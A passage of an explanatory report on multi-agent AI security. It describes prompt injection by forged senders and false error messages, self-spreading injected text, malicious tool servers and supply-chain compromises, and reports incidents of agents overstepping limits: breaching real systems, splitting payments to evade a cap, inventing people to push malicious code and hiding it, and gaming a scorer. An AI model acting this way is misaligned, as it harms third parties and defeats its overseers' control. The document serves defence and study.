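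The assistant could receive the same message from a forged, compromised or honest sender. If the sender is forged, somebody else wrote the message under the bookkeeping agent's name. If it is compromised, the bookkeeping agent wrote the message, but an attacker controls that agent through an injection, a poisoned memory or altered software. If it is honest, the bookkeeping agent passes on bad content while doing its normal job, as in the portal example. Compromised and honest senders can be hard to tell apart when an injection is involved. A reasonable test is whether the agent is still working on the manager's task or has switched to the attacker's.

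### A forged owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed a forged sender in a live test. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, and talked to people and each other on Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

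After an agent refused a researcher's requests, the researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. This failed in the same channel because the agent noticed that the permanent user number didn't match. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation, and the agent accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

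The correct user number was available in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord but not on a service without permanent identities, and the model would still have to compare the sender's number with the owner's. Ordinary software could make that comparison before the model saw the message, so a persuasive tone would make no difference.

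Even a correct label can confuse an agent. In another test, an agent called Flux saw its own user number on its earlier messages and thought a second copy of itself had sent them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy, and realized its mistake after about six minutes.

The researchers looked for single examples of failure and did not estimate how often each one occurs. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which says that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's channels. The case of the forged owner is therefore good evidence that an agent can fail to carry a suspicion over from one conversation to the next, but a well-configured system might have kept the researcher out.

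### Honest agents that pass on an attack

In the attack by Triedman and colleagues, none of the agents is malicious at the start. A user asks a group of agents to show the contents of a file. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, passes the request to a file-reading agent. The file contains a fake error message followed by malicious code. The message says that the contents will appear only if the file is run as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error, as it should. The orchestrator then tries to get around the error by telling a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

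The tests covered AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. In the main version, a web page led the agents to download the file first. The table gives the share of trials in which the malicious code ran.

| Framework and arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
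| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45 to 64 per cent across models. Several of these are lower than the simple means of the figures in the table, so the individual rates are more reliable.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the same malicious action, it refused 72 per cent of the time and never carried the action out. Safety training that works on a direct request evidently gives little protection when the request appears as an error blocking a harmless task. Three older injection texts also failed almost every time. The researchers conclude that they have found a new kind of attack. The false error is still an indirect prompt injection, but it looks like a routine status report,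 unlike the older texts.

One agent's caution did not always protect the group. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. Testing each agent separately would miss both failures.

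All four models date from 2024, and newer ones do better, as GPT-5.5 did in the multi-agent tests of CaMeL. But an attacker might still adapt by imitating a particular system's error messages.

Bad content can also reach other agents without an attacker. Ash, one of the agents in the live study, published an account of how it had handled a researcher's secret password. An agent outside the laboratory then added Ash to a list of offenders, accusing it of stealing credentials, although the researcher had sent the password voluntarily.

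### Instructions that copy themselves

A compromised agent can compromise the next agent that reads its output. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this with injected text that contained instructions for each agent to abandon its task, take an action suited to its role, and copy the whole text into its output. The text also carried a shared note to which each agent could add stolen data. In a data theft, the agent that read the outside document passed the text to a database agent, which added customer records to the note. A coding agent then wrote a program to send the records out.

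Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in a chain of agents, the first of which read an email, a PDF or a web page. They used 360 pairs of user requests and attacks to test scams, malware and manipulated content. They compared attack text that copied itself with text that only told the first agent what to say to the second.

When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded about 14 per cent more often than the simpler text on GPT-4o and 209 per cent more often on GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying text's success rate fell by about 20 per cent, but the simpler text seldom got past the second agent. The one exception was data theft with a shared history and more than three agents, where the simpler text succeeded about 8 per cent more often, probably because copying a long text gave each agent another chance to make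 a mistake.

The attacks failed more often on GPT-3.5 than on the stronger GPT-4o. Among the failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o ignored the attacker's text in 66 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9 per cent. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but failed. A weak model may therefore look safe in such a test only because it cannot carry out the attacker's plan, and that protection disappears when a company upgrades to a stronger model.

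Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents talked in random pairs and one agent started with the malicious text. The text reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 agents in a larger one after about 10.7. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so even a text that spread in every conversation would need at least four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50.

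### When an attack keeps spreading

The calculation that epidemiologists use for a disease shows what determines whether such an attack spreads. Suppose the assistants of many companies exchange messages. Each compromised assistant sends the malicious text to k others and compromises each of them with probability p. The expected number of new cases per case is

R = k × p.

With four contacts and a 30 per cent chance of transmission, R is 1.2. With three contacts it is 0.9.

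The expected number of new cases in round g is Rᵍ. If R is 1.2, the tenth round adds about six cases, bringing the total to about 32, and the rounds keep growing. If R is 0.9, the rounds shrink, and the expected total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases, including the first. Removing one contact from each agent lowers R from 1.2 to 0.9, so an attack that could have grown without limit dies out instead.

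An attack can die out even if each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average. With four contacts, the first assistant compromises nobody 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). The probability q that the attack dies out at some point satisfies q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴, so q is about 60 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, that none of those contacts is already compromised, that each transmission is independent and equally likely to succeed, and that nobody cleans up compromised agents in the meantime. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

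In a closed group, agents that carry the text soon start contacting others that already have it. If a share s of the agents is still unaffected, each case produces only R × s new ones. With R at 1.2, this falls below one once more than a sixth of the agents carry the text. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, the text likewise spread quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer agents remained unaffected.

Transmission also depends on the message and the model. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which introduces a defence against spread between agents, measured how many agents in a group gave wrong or malicious answers without any defence. Misleading answers to common-sense questions affected 59.3 per cent of agents with one model and 79.3 per cent with another. Misleading answers to school mathematics problems affected 18.0 and 11.0 per cent respectively, perhaps because an agent can check the arithmetic itself,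 whereas it cannot check Harlow's account number by calculation.

The most doubtful assumption is that agents fail independently, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Suppose the 30 per cent figure means that three malicious texts in ten work on every copy of a model and the other seven work on none. A text that works then compromises all four contacts, so its R is 4, and one that doesn't work never spreads. The average R is still 1.2, but an attacker who tries several texts will probably find one that reaches every agent.

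The number of contacts depends on how long an agent stays compromised. Agents in the simulated towns recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The malicious text included a request for the highest score, which raised GPT-4o's rating from an average of 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without that request, other memories displaced the text and the outbreak ended after three turns. Deleting memories or letting them expire can therefore reduce R even if it does not make any single transmission less likely.

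Keeping R below one protects a large network but may not protect the office, because a single transmission from the bookkeeping agent to the assistant is enough to lose the £480.

### Suspicion and cooperation

Making agents more suspicious of each other can also lower R, but it may make them cooperate less effectively. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction intended to spread until the agent controlling the laboratory robot caused an explosion.

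The researchers tried four defences. Two were general safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading. The other two were what the researchers call vaccines, false memories in which the agent had safely handled a malicious message on a different subject. In the passive vaccine the agent refused, and in the active one it also warned the other agents.

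Across five OpenAI models, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7 per cent of runs without a defence. This rose to 87.2 per cent with passive instructions, 87.8 per cent with active instructions, 83.3 per cent with passive vaccines and 90.0 per cent with active vaccines. Each figure comes from 180 runs, so active vaccines beat active instructions by only four runs, which could easily be chance. There were also large differences within these averages. GPT-4o-mini avoided the explosion in only half its runs with no defence or with the passive vaccine, but in 86.1 per cent with the active vaccine.

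To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests in 5,400 separate trials. They report that the defences tended to make agents less cooperative, and that for some models the safest agents were also the least helpful. The vaccines, however, did not reduce cooperation on average. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, agents accepted 87.1 per cent of the requests without a defence, 87.5 per cent with the passive vaccine and 87.6 per cent with the active one. The loss of cooperation thus seems to depend on the defence and the model, and a company has to measure cooperation as well as attacks to find out how much it is losing.

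Agents that have learned from the active defences to spread warnings might also spread false ones, though the experiment did not test this. One of the malicious instructions was an urgent warning that terrorists had taken over the laboratory, with a request to notify everyone.

Research on larger groups of agents is still scarce. Baek and colleagues found that the attacks in their 22 experimental studies mostly targeted single agents. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources in *Agents of Chaos*, which shares its title with the live study but has different authors. Only four of those sources came under the review's search for attacks that spread between agents.

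### What an agent reads from a tool server

Tools from other companies also put text into an agent's context, and unlike another agent's message, they come with code that runs. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, in which a program called a tool server offers tools either on the user's computer or over the internet. When the agent's software connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the values it needs. The software puts this list into the model's context so that the model can decide which tool to call. After each call, it adds the server's result to the context.

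A tool's description is meant to influence the model, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise it as anything else. Suppose the office installs a tool that looks up postage rates, and its description includes a request for agents to send the recipient's name, account number and payment amount with every query so that the quotation is accurate. The assistant may supply them because the tool appears to need them. A description can also affect a job that doesn't use the tool. If it includes an instruction to look up postage before every payment, the model reads that instruction even when the manager has only asked it to pay an invoice. Truong-Le and colleagues note that deceptive descriptions can bias both which tool an agent chooses and what values it sends to that tool.

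A skill is a set of instructions for a particular kind of job, often with scripts that the agent can run. The office might install one for preparing tax returns. The agent usually sees a short summary first and loads the full instructions when a job seems to need them. A skill resembles the learned procedures in an agent's memory, except that a stranger may have written it. A malicious skill can direct the agent to read passwords, change files or contact an outside server.

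Agents can also pass skills to one another without a public registry. In the live study, the researchers asked an agent called Doug to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's instructions did not suit Mira's machine at first, and the two solved the problem over several messages. In a separate test, Ash and Flux relayed messages to each other for about an hour and wrote a shared skill for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. Both cases were harmless, but an agent could pass on a bad procedure the same way, and the recipient would have only the sender's assurance that it was sound.

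Truong-Le and colleagues separate attacks that need a model to follow some text from attacks that work through code. The difference matters for defence because a detector that reads tool descriptions might catch the request for account numbers in the postage tool, but it would miss a tool with a harmless description whose code copied the assistant's files.

### Tools that change after approval

A company usually examines a tool once, when installing it, but the tool can change afterwards. The operator of a remote server can alter its tools' descriptions or code at any time, and the company has no earlier copy to compare. A tool on the company's own computer stays the same until somebody updates it, though many systems install updates automatically.

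An update in 2025 made a package called postmark-mcp malicious. The package let agents send email through the service Postmark, which had not published it. The security company Koi Security reported that the first fifteen versions worked normally and the next added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Nothing suspicious appeared in the text the model read, so an agent could follow the user's instructions, call the right tool with the right values, and still disclose the message.

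In February 2026 somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of the command-line package for Cline, a programming agent. According to Cline, the agent's own code was unchanged, but an added installation script also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same script could have installed anything. Shortly before, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how an attacker could use the title of a bug report to hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, and from there obtain the company's publishing credentials. An injection into one agent could in this way affect the computers of people who had never seen the injected text.

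The Postmark and Cline cases call for different checks. The Postmark package's regular developer published the harmful version, so confirming the publisher's identity would not have revealed the change. In the Cline case, an impostor used a valid credential to publish.

### What each defence can establish

Four common defences help with different parts of the problem.

| Defence | Forged sender | Compromised sender | Honest sender with bad content |
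|---|---|---|---|
| Message signing | Blocks the message if the keys are safe | No help, because the agent signs the attacker's message | No help |
| Role limits | Limit what the message can cause | Limit what the agent can do or request | Limit what follows from the error |
| Restricted communication paths | Reduce the places from which a forgery can arrive | Slow the spread | Keep outside text away from agents with powerful tools |
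| Software provenance | No help with messages | Can keep out altered software that would compromise the agent | No help |

To sign a message m, the sender uses a secret key to compute a signature σ that anyone with the matching public key can check:

σ = Sign(secret key, m), and Verify(public key, m, σ) = true or false.

If the signature check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed exactly this message. Such a check would have exposed the false owner in the live study, in either channel. The message should also name its recipient and include a date or serial number, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine request to pay £480 and send it again next week. Software has to do the checking, since a model can be persuaded to skip it.

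As with signed memory records, these measures don't make a message's content true. In the portal example, the bookkeeping agent would sign the request to change Harlow's account, and the assistant would still pay the thief. A signature could even do harm if it led the assistant to trust the account number more.

The experiments on self-copying text suggest the same. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message, as a simple label rather than a signature. The label alone reduced successful attacks by only 5 per cent. Combined with special symbols marking text from other agents, it stopped every attack. Combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, it reduced the success rate to 3 per cent. These combinations may be less robust than the results suggest, because the symbols alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers changed the format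 of the malicious text, after which 76 per cent of attacks succeeded.

The assistant would need a record of where the account number came from as well as who sent it. The labels that CaMeL attaches to data could provide this record if agents passed them along with the data.

Role limits determine what an agent may ask for as well as what it may do. The bookkeeping agent could be allowed to report a mismatch in Harlow's details but not to order a change. Muruaga goes further and treats every message from another agent as data, never as authorisation, so permission comes only from a signed record that software keeps outside the models. This works whether the sender is forged, compromised or wrong. However, the assistant could still believe a false statement within the sender's role, such as a report that Harlow's invoice is still unpaid, and pay twice.

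Restricting communication paths reduces the number of contacts in the spread calculation, but that number matters less than which agents the contacts connect. Triedman and colleagues found that the attack worked both when agents took turns in a fixed order and when all messages went through an orchestrator. An orchestrator limits which agents can communicate directly, but it still passes the false error from the file reader to the agent that can run code. A useful restriction would let the file reader return text to the user but give it no way to trigger code. The agents would then be unable to recover from some genuine errors, and such recovery is much of the reason for having an orchestrator.

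Software provenance is a record of who built a package, from what source code, and whether it has changed since. The simplest use is to fix the exact version of each tool and a fingerprint computed from its files, and refuse anything else until someone has reviewed it. An office that had stayed on an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have kept its email private. It would also have missed any security fixes in later versions, so someone has to review new versions.

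A signed record from the developer's build system can expose a release that a thief uploads from another computer. But an attacker who gets malicious code into the build system gets a valid record for it. Remote tool servers are even harder to check, because the office never receives the code. The office can compare today's tool descriptions with the ones it approved and stop when they differ, but it has to trust the operator about what the server does with the data.

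## Unauthorised actions with no outside attacker

In the attacks described so far, somebody outside the office wants the £480. An agent can also take actions nobody permitted while working on the task its manager set, with no malicious text in its context.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they can reach and what they want. If it lists only outside attackers, the defences built on it mostly look for signs of one. A detector finds no injection in the incoming mail because there is none, and provenance labels correctly mark the manager's request as trusted. CaMeL stops outside text from changing the plan, but here the harm comes from how the agent carries out a trusted request. Narrow permissions still help, provided the agent cannot get more than its owner gave it, but agents did get more in several incidents in 2026.

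### Three ways to exceed a permission

Suppose the manager tells the office assistant to do whatever it takes to settle Harlow's account by Friday, but forgets to mention that she is disputing one of Harlow's invoices. The assistant pays the disputed invoice. The software allowed the payment and her instruction seemed to require it, so the fault lies in an ambiguous or mistaken grant of access.

In a second version, the manager is testing the assistant and tells it that it is connected to a practice copy of the bank's system. A technician has connected it to the real system, so the practice payments leave the company's account. The environment is misconfigured, and the assistant is acting on a false statement that the manager also believes.

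In a third version, the assistant is not allowed to pay more than £1,000 without approval. Harlow sends an invoice for £1,400 while the manager is away, and the assistant disregards this clear limit by making two payments of £700.

An investigator should be able to identify the first cause from the wording of the grant and the second from the system's settings. For the third, the investigator needs the agent's record of its reasoning, to see whether it had noticed the limit when it acted. Most real cases involve more than one cause.

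### Internet access without stated limits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Staff did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed this instruction.

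AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent files to strangers and tried to plant prompt injections for other people's coding assistants. For the owners of those assistants, this was an ordinary outside attack, although no person had planned it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

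Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

The broad grant was only one cause. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly but still went beyond the task. AISI has mixed evidence on whether the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

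### A simulation connected to real systems

In Anthropic's tests with an outside company, Irregular, models had to break into an invented organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

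Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which obtained one company's credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model collected and then used that company's credentials. An internal research model, unable to reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

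The false prompt explains how these runs started but only partly explains how they continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually noted in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then convinced itself that this was not the real internet, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. It was also the newest of the three models, but Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents under different conditions are not a controlled comparison.

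### Limits the agents knew about

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in an assigned program. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that could fetch approved software packages but were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

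According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had internet access from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI let one researcher from Redwood Research and two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had authorised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

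Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. On such a task, an agent that respects its limits can only report failure. The research model that did most of the damage rarely gave up, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent.

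OpenAI's report describes agents looking for answers online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they inferred from a published paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not implemented that check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

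Wijk and colleagues quote transcripts in which agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and gave reasons for joining anyway. These transcripts are evidence against Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. However, the investigation covered only about a week of activity, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and there was so much text that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. The researchers say that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

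The Australian case began during an internal test in June, when an OpenAI agent had the much more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicine. It visited a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and the portal blocked some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around these blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

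Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (December 2026) quotes OpenAI's email describing the breach to the agency that runs the portal. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor and the agent's contacts with other Australian sites entirely normal. But the article reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Both accounts can be right if the minister was referring only to what the agent obtained.

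### How long the breaches went unnoticed

| Case | Unauthorised activity began | Developer or tester recognised it | Affected organisation learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest incidents | 23–24 July, in a review of old runs | 27 July, when Anthropic sent notices |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July, after a security alert | Before AISI published its report |
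| Hugging Face | 11 July, on Hugging Face's systems | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | By 16 July, from its own investigation |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, in a review of old runs | 10 September, by email from OpenAI |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

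The Australian government waited longest to be told after the developer knew. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, a delay it attributed to validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed the report to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

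Most of the affected organisations did not detect the intrusions. The two companies that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why government systems missed the breach. The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review old runs, and a retrospective review also uncovered the Medicare breach. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and their number depends on which developers have looked for them.

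Staff also didn't always stop the agents after detecting a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package service, and they shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. AISI, by contrast, stopped every run within an hour of its alert, although its agents had already been active for three days.

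### What the test conditions imply for ordinary use

All these agents ran without some of the safeguards in customer products. Developers remove filters for such tests to find out what a model can do if someone gets past the filters. The models in Anthropic's tests still had their safety training.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls in its programming agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both companies were assessing their own products.

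Even if safeguards make unauthorised actions a hundred times rarer, they may still be a problem across many runs. Suppose one run in 50 goes out of bounds without safeguards and one in 5,000 with them. A company that starts 10,000 runs a day would still have about two incidents daily. The real rate in ordinary work could be far lower, since few office tasks involve hacking or are impossible to complete. Nobody has published a measured rate for these models in ordinary work, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

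Safeguards also differ in what they catch. A filter for hacking would not flag the office assistant for splitting a £1,400 payment in two. Preventing that depends on the model's training, the assistant's instructions and a limit in the payment software that applies to the combined total.

The Medicare breach is the most relevant to ordinary deployments, because nobody had asked that agent to attack anything. The earliest precursor in OpenAI's report also involved an ordinary task. During training on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through the block. Dead links and missing files are common in office work. Both agents lacked the usual product safeguards, so the cases show that an ordinary task can lead a model to take unauthorised actions, but not that finished products often do so.

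### Security failure or alignment failure

Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want, including limits they would take for granted. A security failure, in this dispute, is a weakness in the systems around the model. Whether a case is labelled an alignment failure or a security failure affects who has to fix it and whether a review of agent security would count it.

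Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it accepts that the distinction isn't sharp. On that view, the people who build and run tests have to do most of the work, by checking every network connection, stating which systems are in scope and watching the runs. Anthropic has an interest in this classification because it puts little blame on the model, but it also says in its report that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and that the model needs more training.

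OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage of the technical report. The strongest evidence comes from training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. Better network controls would not remove that habit, so the people who design training tasks and rewards have to address it.

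IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on management, pointing to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the executives who decide when staff must stop a test would be responsible for fixing those gaps.

One way to weigh these labels is to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. If the network had been properly sealed, the same models would not have breached any of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents. Opus 4.7 would have done less damage, even on the open network, if it had stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic's label therefore fits the start of its incidents better than what Opus 4.7 did later. At Hugging Face, either a stronger sandbox or agents that accepted failure could have prevented the attack, so both labels apply. In the Australian case, OpenAI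 has to deal with an agent that ignored refusals, and the government has to repair a portal that a human intruder could also have entered.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This gives developers a good reason to work on training, but a company that rents an agent cannot retrain the model. It can only restrict what the agent can reach, monitor it or choose a different supplier. Its security therefore has to allow for a tendency to overstep, as it would for any other property of the product.

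### What developers changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It now bars internet access in high-risk tests and is placing them behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one broken layer should no longer be enough for a model to escape the test environment. It is also building a way to halt every run of a given kind at once, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and centralising incident response. This last change addresses the on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

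Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside partners, and began talks with METR about an independent review. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

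AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it is auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour. METR wants such reviews to become routine. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents of this kind and to have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. These investigations would also examine how training produced the behaviour.

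Some remedies take little work. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. This might help an agent that misunderstands its situation, but it would have done little to stop the agents at Hugging Face, which recognised that they were out of scope. AISI is adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, which removes one reason to look for a forbidden one. An office can't guarantee that every job has a permitted solution, but it can tell its assistant to report a blocked payment and leave it unpaid, and count that report as a job done properly.

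## How systematic reviews find, select and code the studies

A systematic review is meant to show how much of a security problem researchers have examined. An experiment can show that an attack works on a particular agent, and an incident can show that a failure happens in practice, but neither can show how much has been studied. Reviewers state in advance how they will search for, select and analyse studies, so that other people can check the work. The selected studies form the corpus. Reviewers then code the corpus by assigning each study to defined categories, so that they can count and compare the studies.

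Three reviews of agent security published in 2026 cover much the same subject, but Ling and colleagues include 247 studies, Chu includes 116, and Baek and colleagues include 66. Much of the difference comes from decisions about what to search for and which studies to accept.

### Questions and protocol

Under Kitchenham and Charters' 2007 guidelines for software engineering, reviewers should begin with a protocol, a written plan for the questions, search, selection and coding. A fixed plan makes it harder to change the rules after seeing which studies would support a favoured conclusion. Ling and colleagues cite these guidelines for their selection procedure.

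A review's question determines what its reviewers record. Chu asks which parts of an agent's architecture researchers have studied most, so every paper needs a place on a grid. Baek and colleagues ask which known threats researchers have tested. They therefore single out the 22 studies that carried out an attack and released at least one artifact, such as code, attack prompts, data or test scripts.

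The table compares the three designs. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review, or without it.

| | Ling and colleagues | Chu | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | 2023 to April 2026 | January 2021 to April 2026 | 2022 to 2026 |
| Where they searched | Six sources | Four databases | Six databases |
| Other ways of finding papers | Citations, suggestions from a language model | Citations | Citations, extra searches on new topics |
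| Records at the first count | 275 | 1,634 | Not given |
| Corpus | 247 | 116 | 66, of which 22 are attack studies with public artifacts |
| Preprints | Yes, 169 of the 247 | Up to 2024, only with 20 citations; later ones under an exception | Yes, if they add new threats or results |
| Coding | By hand, no agreement figure | One person, no agreement figure | No agreement figure in the methods section |

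### Search terms, databases and dates

A search string joins alternatives with OR and requirements with AND. A simplified one might be:

```
("LLM agent" OR "AI agent" OR "multi-agent")
AND ("prompt injection" OR "poisoning" OR "vulnerability")
```

The database returns only records that contain at least one term from each line of the query. Chu combined six agent terms with nine security terms, making 54 pairs. Broad terms return many irrelevant papers. "Multi-agent" also matches research on groups of robots, and "vulnerability" matches papers about agents that look for weaknesses in other people's software.

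Omitting a relevant search term is worse than retrieving irrelevant papers. Reviewers can discard irrelevant papers, though this takes time, but they never see the papers the search misses. Chu acknowledges that the search can miss work that describes an agent by another name, such as "LLM-driven web crawler".

Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 papers in *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* and printed their two search strings in full, so anyone can test them. Neither string contains the word "agentic". The title of the study that introduced the MINJA attack, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, contains none of the 16 threat terms in the first string, so that search could find the study only through other parts of its record, such as the abstract.

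The choice of database matters as much as the search terms. Metin and colleagues searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science, which mainly index published work. Chu and Baek and colleagues also searched Google Scholar and the main preprint server, where new attacks usually appear first.

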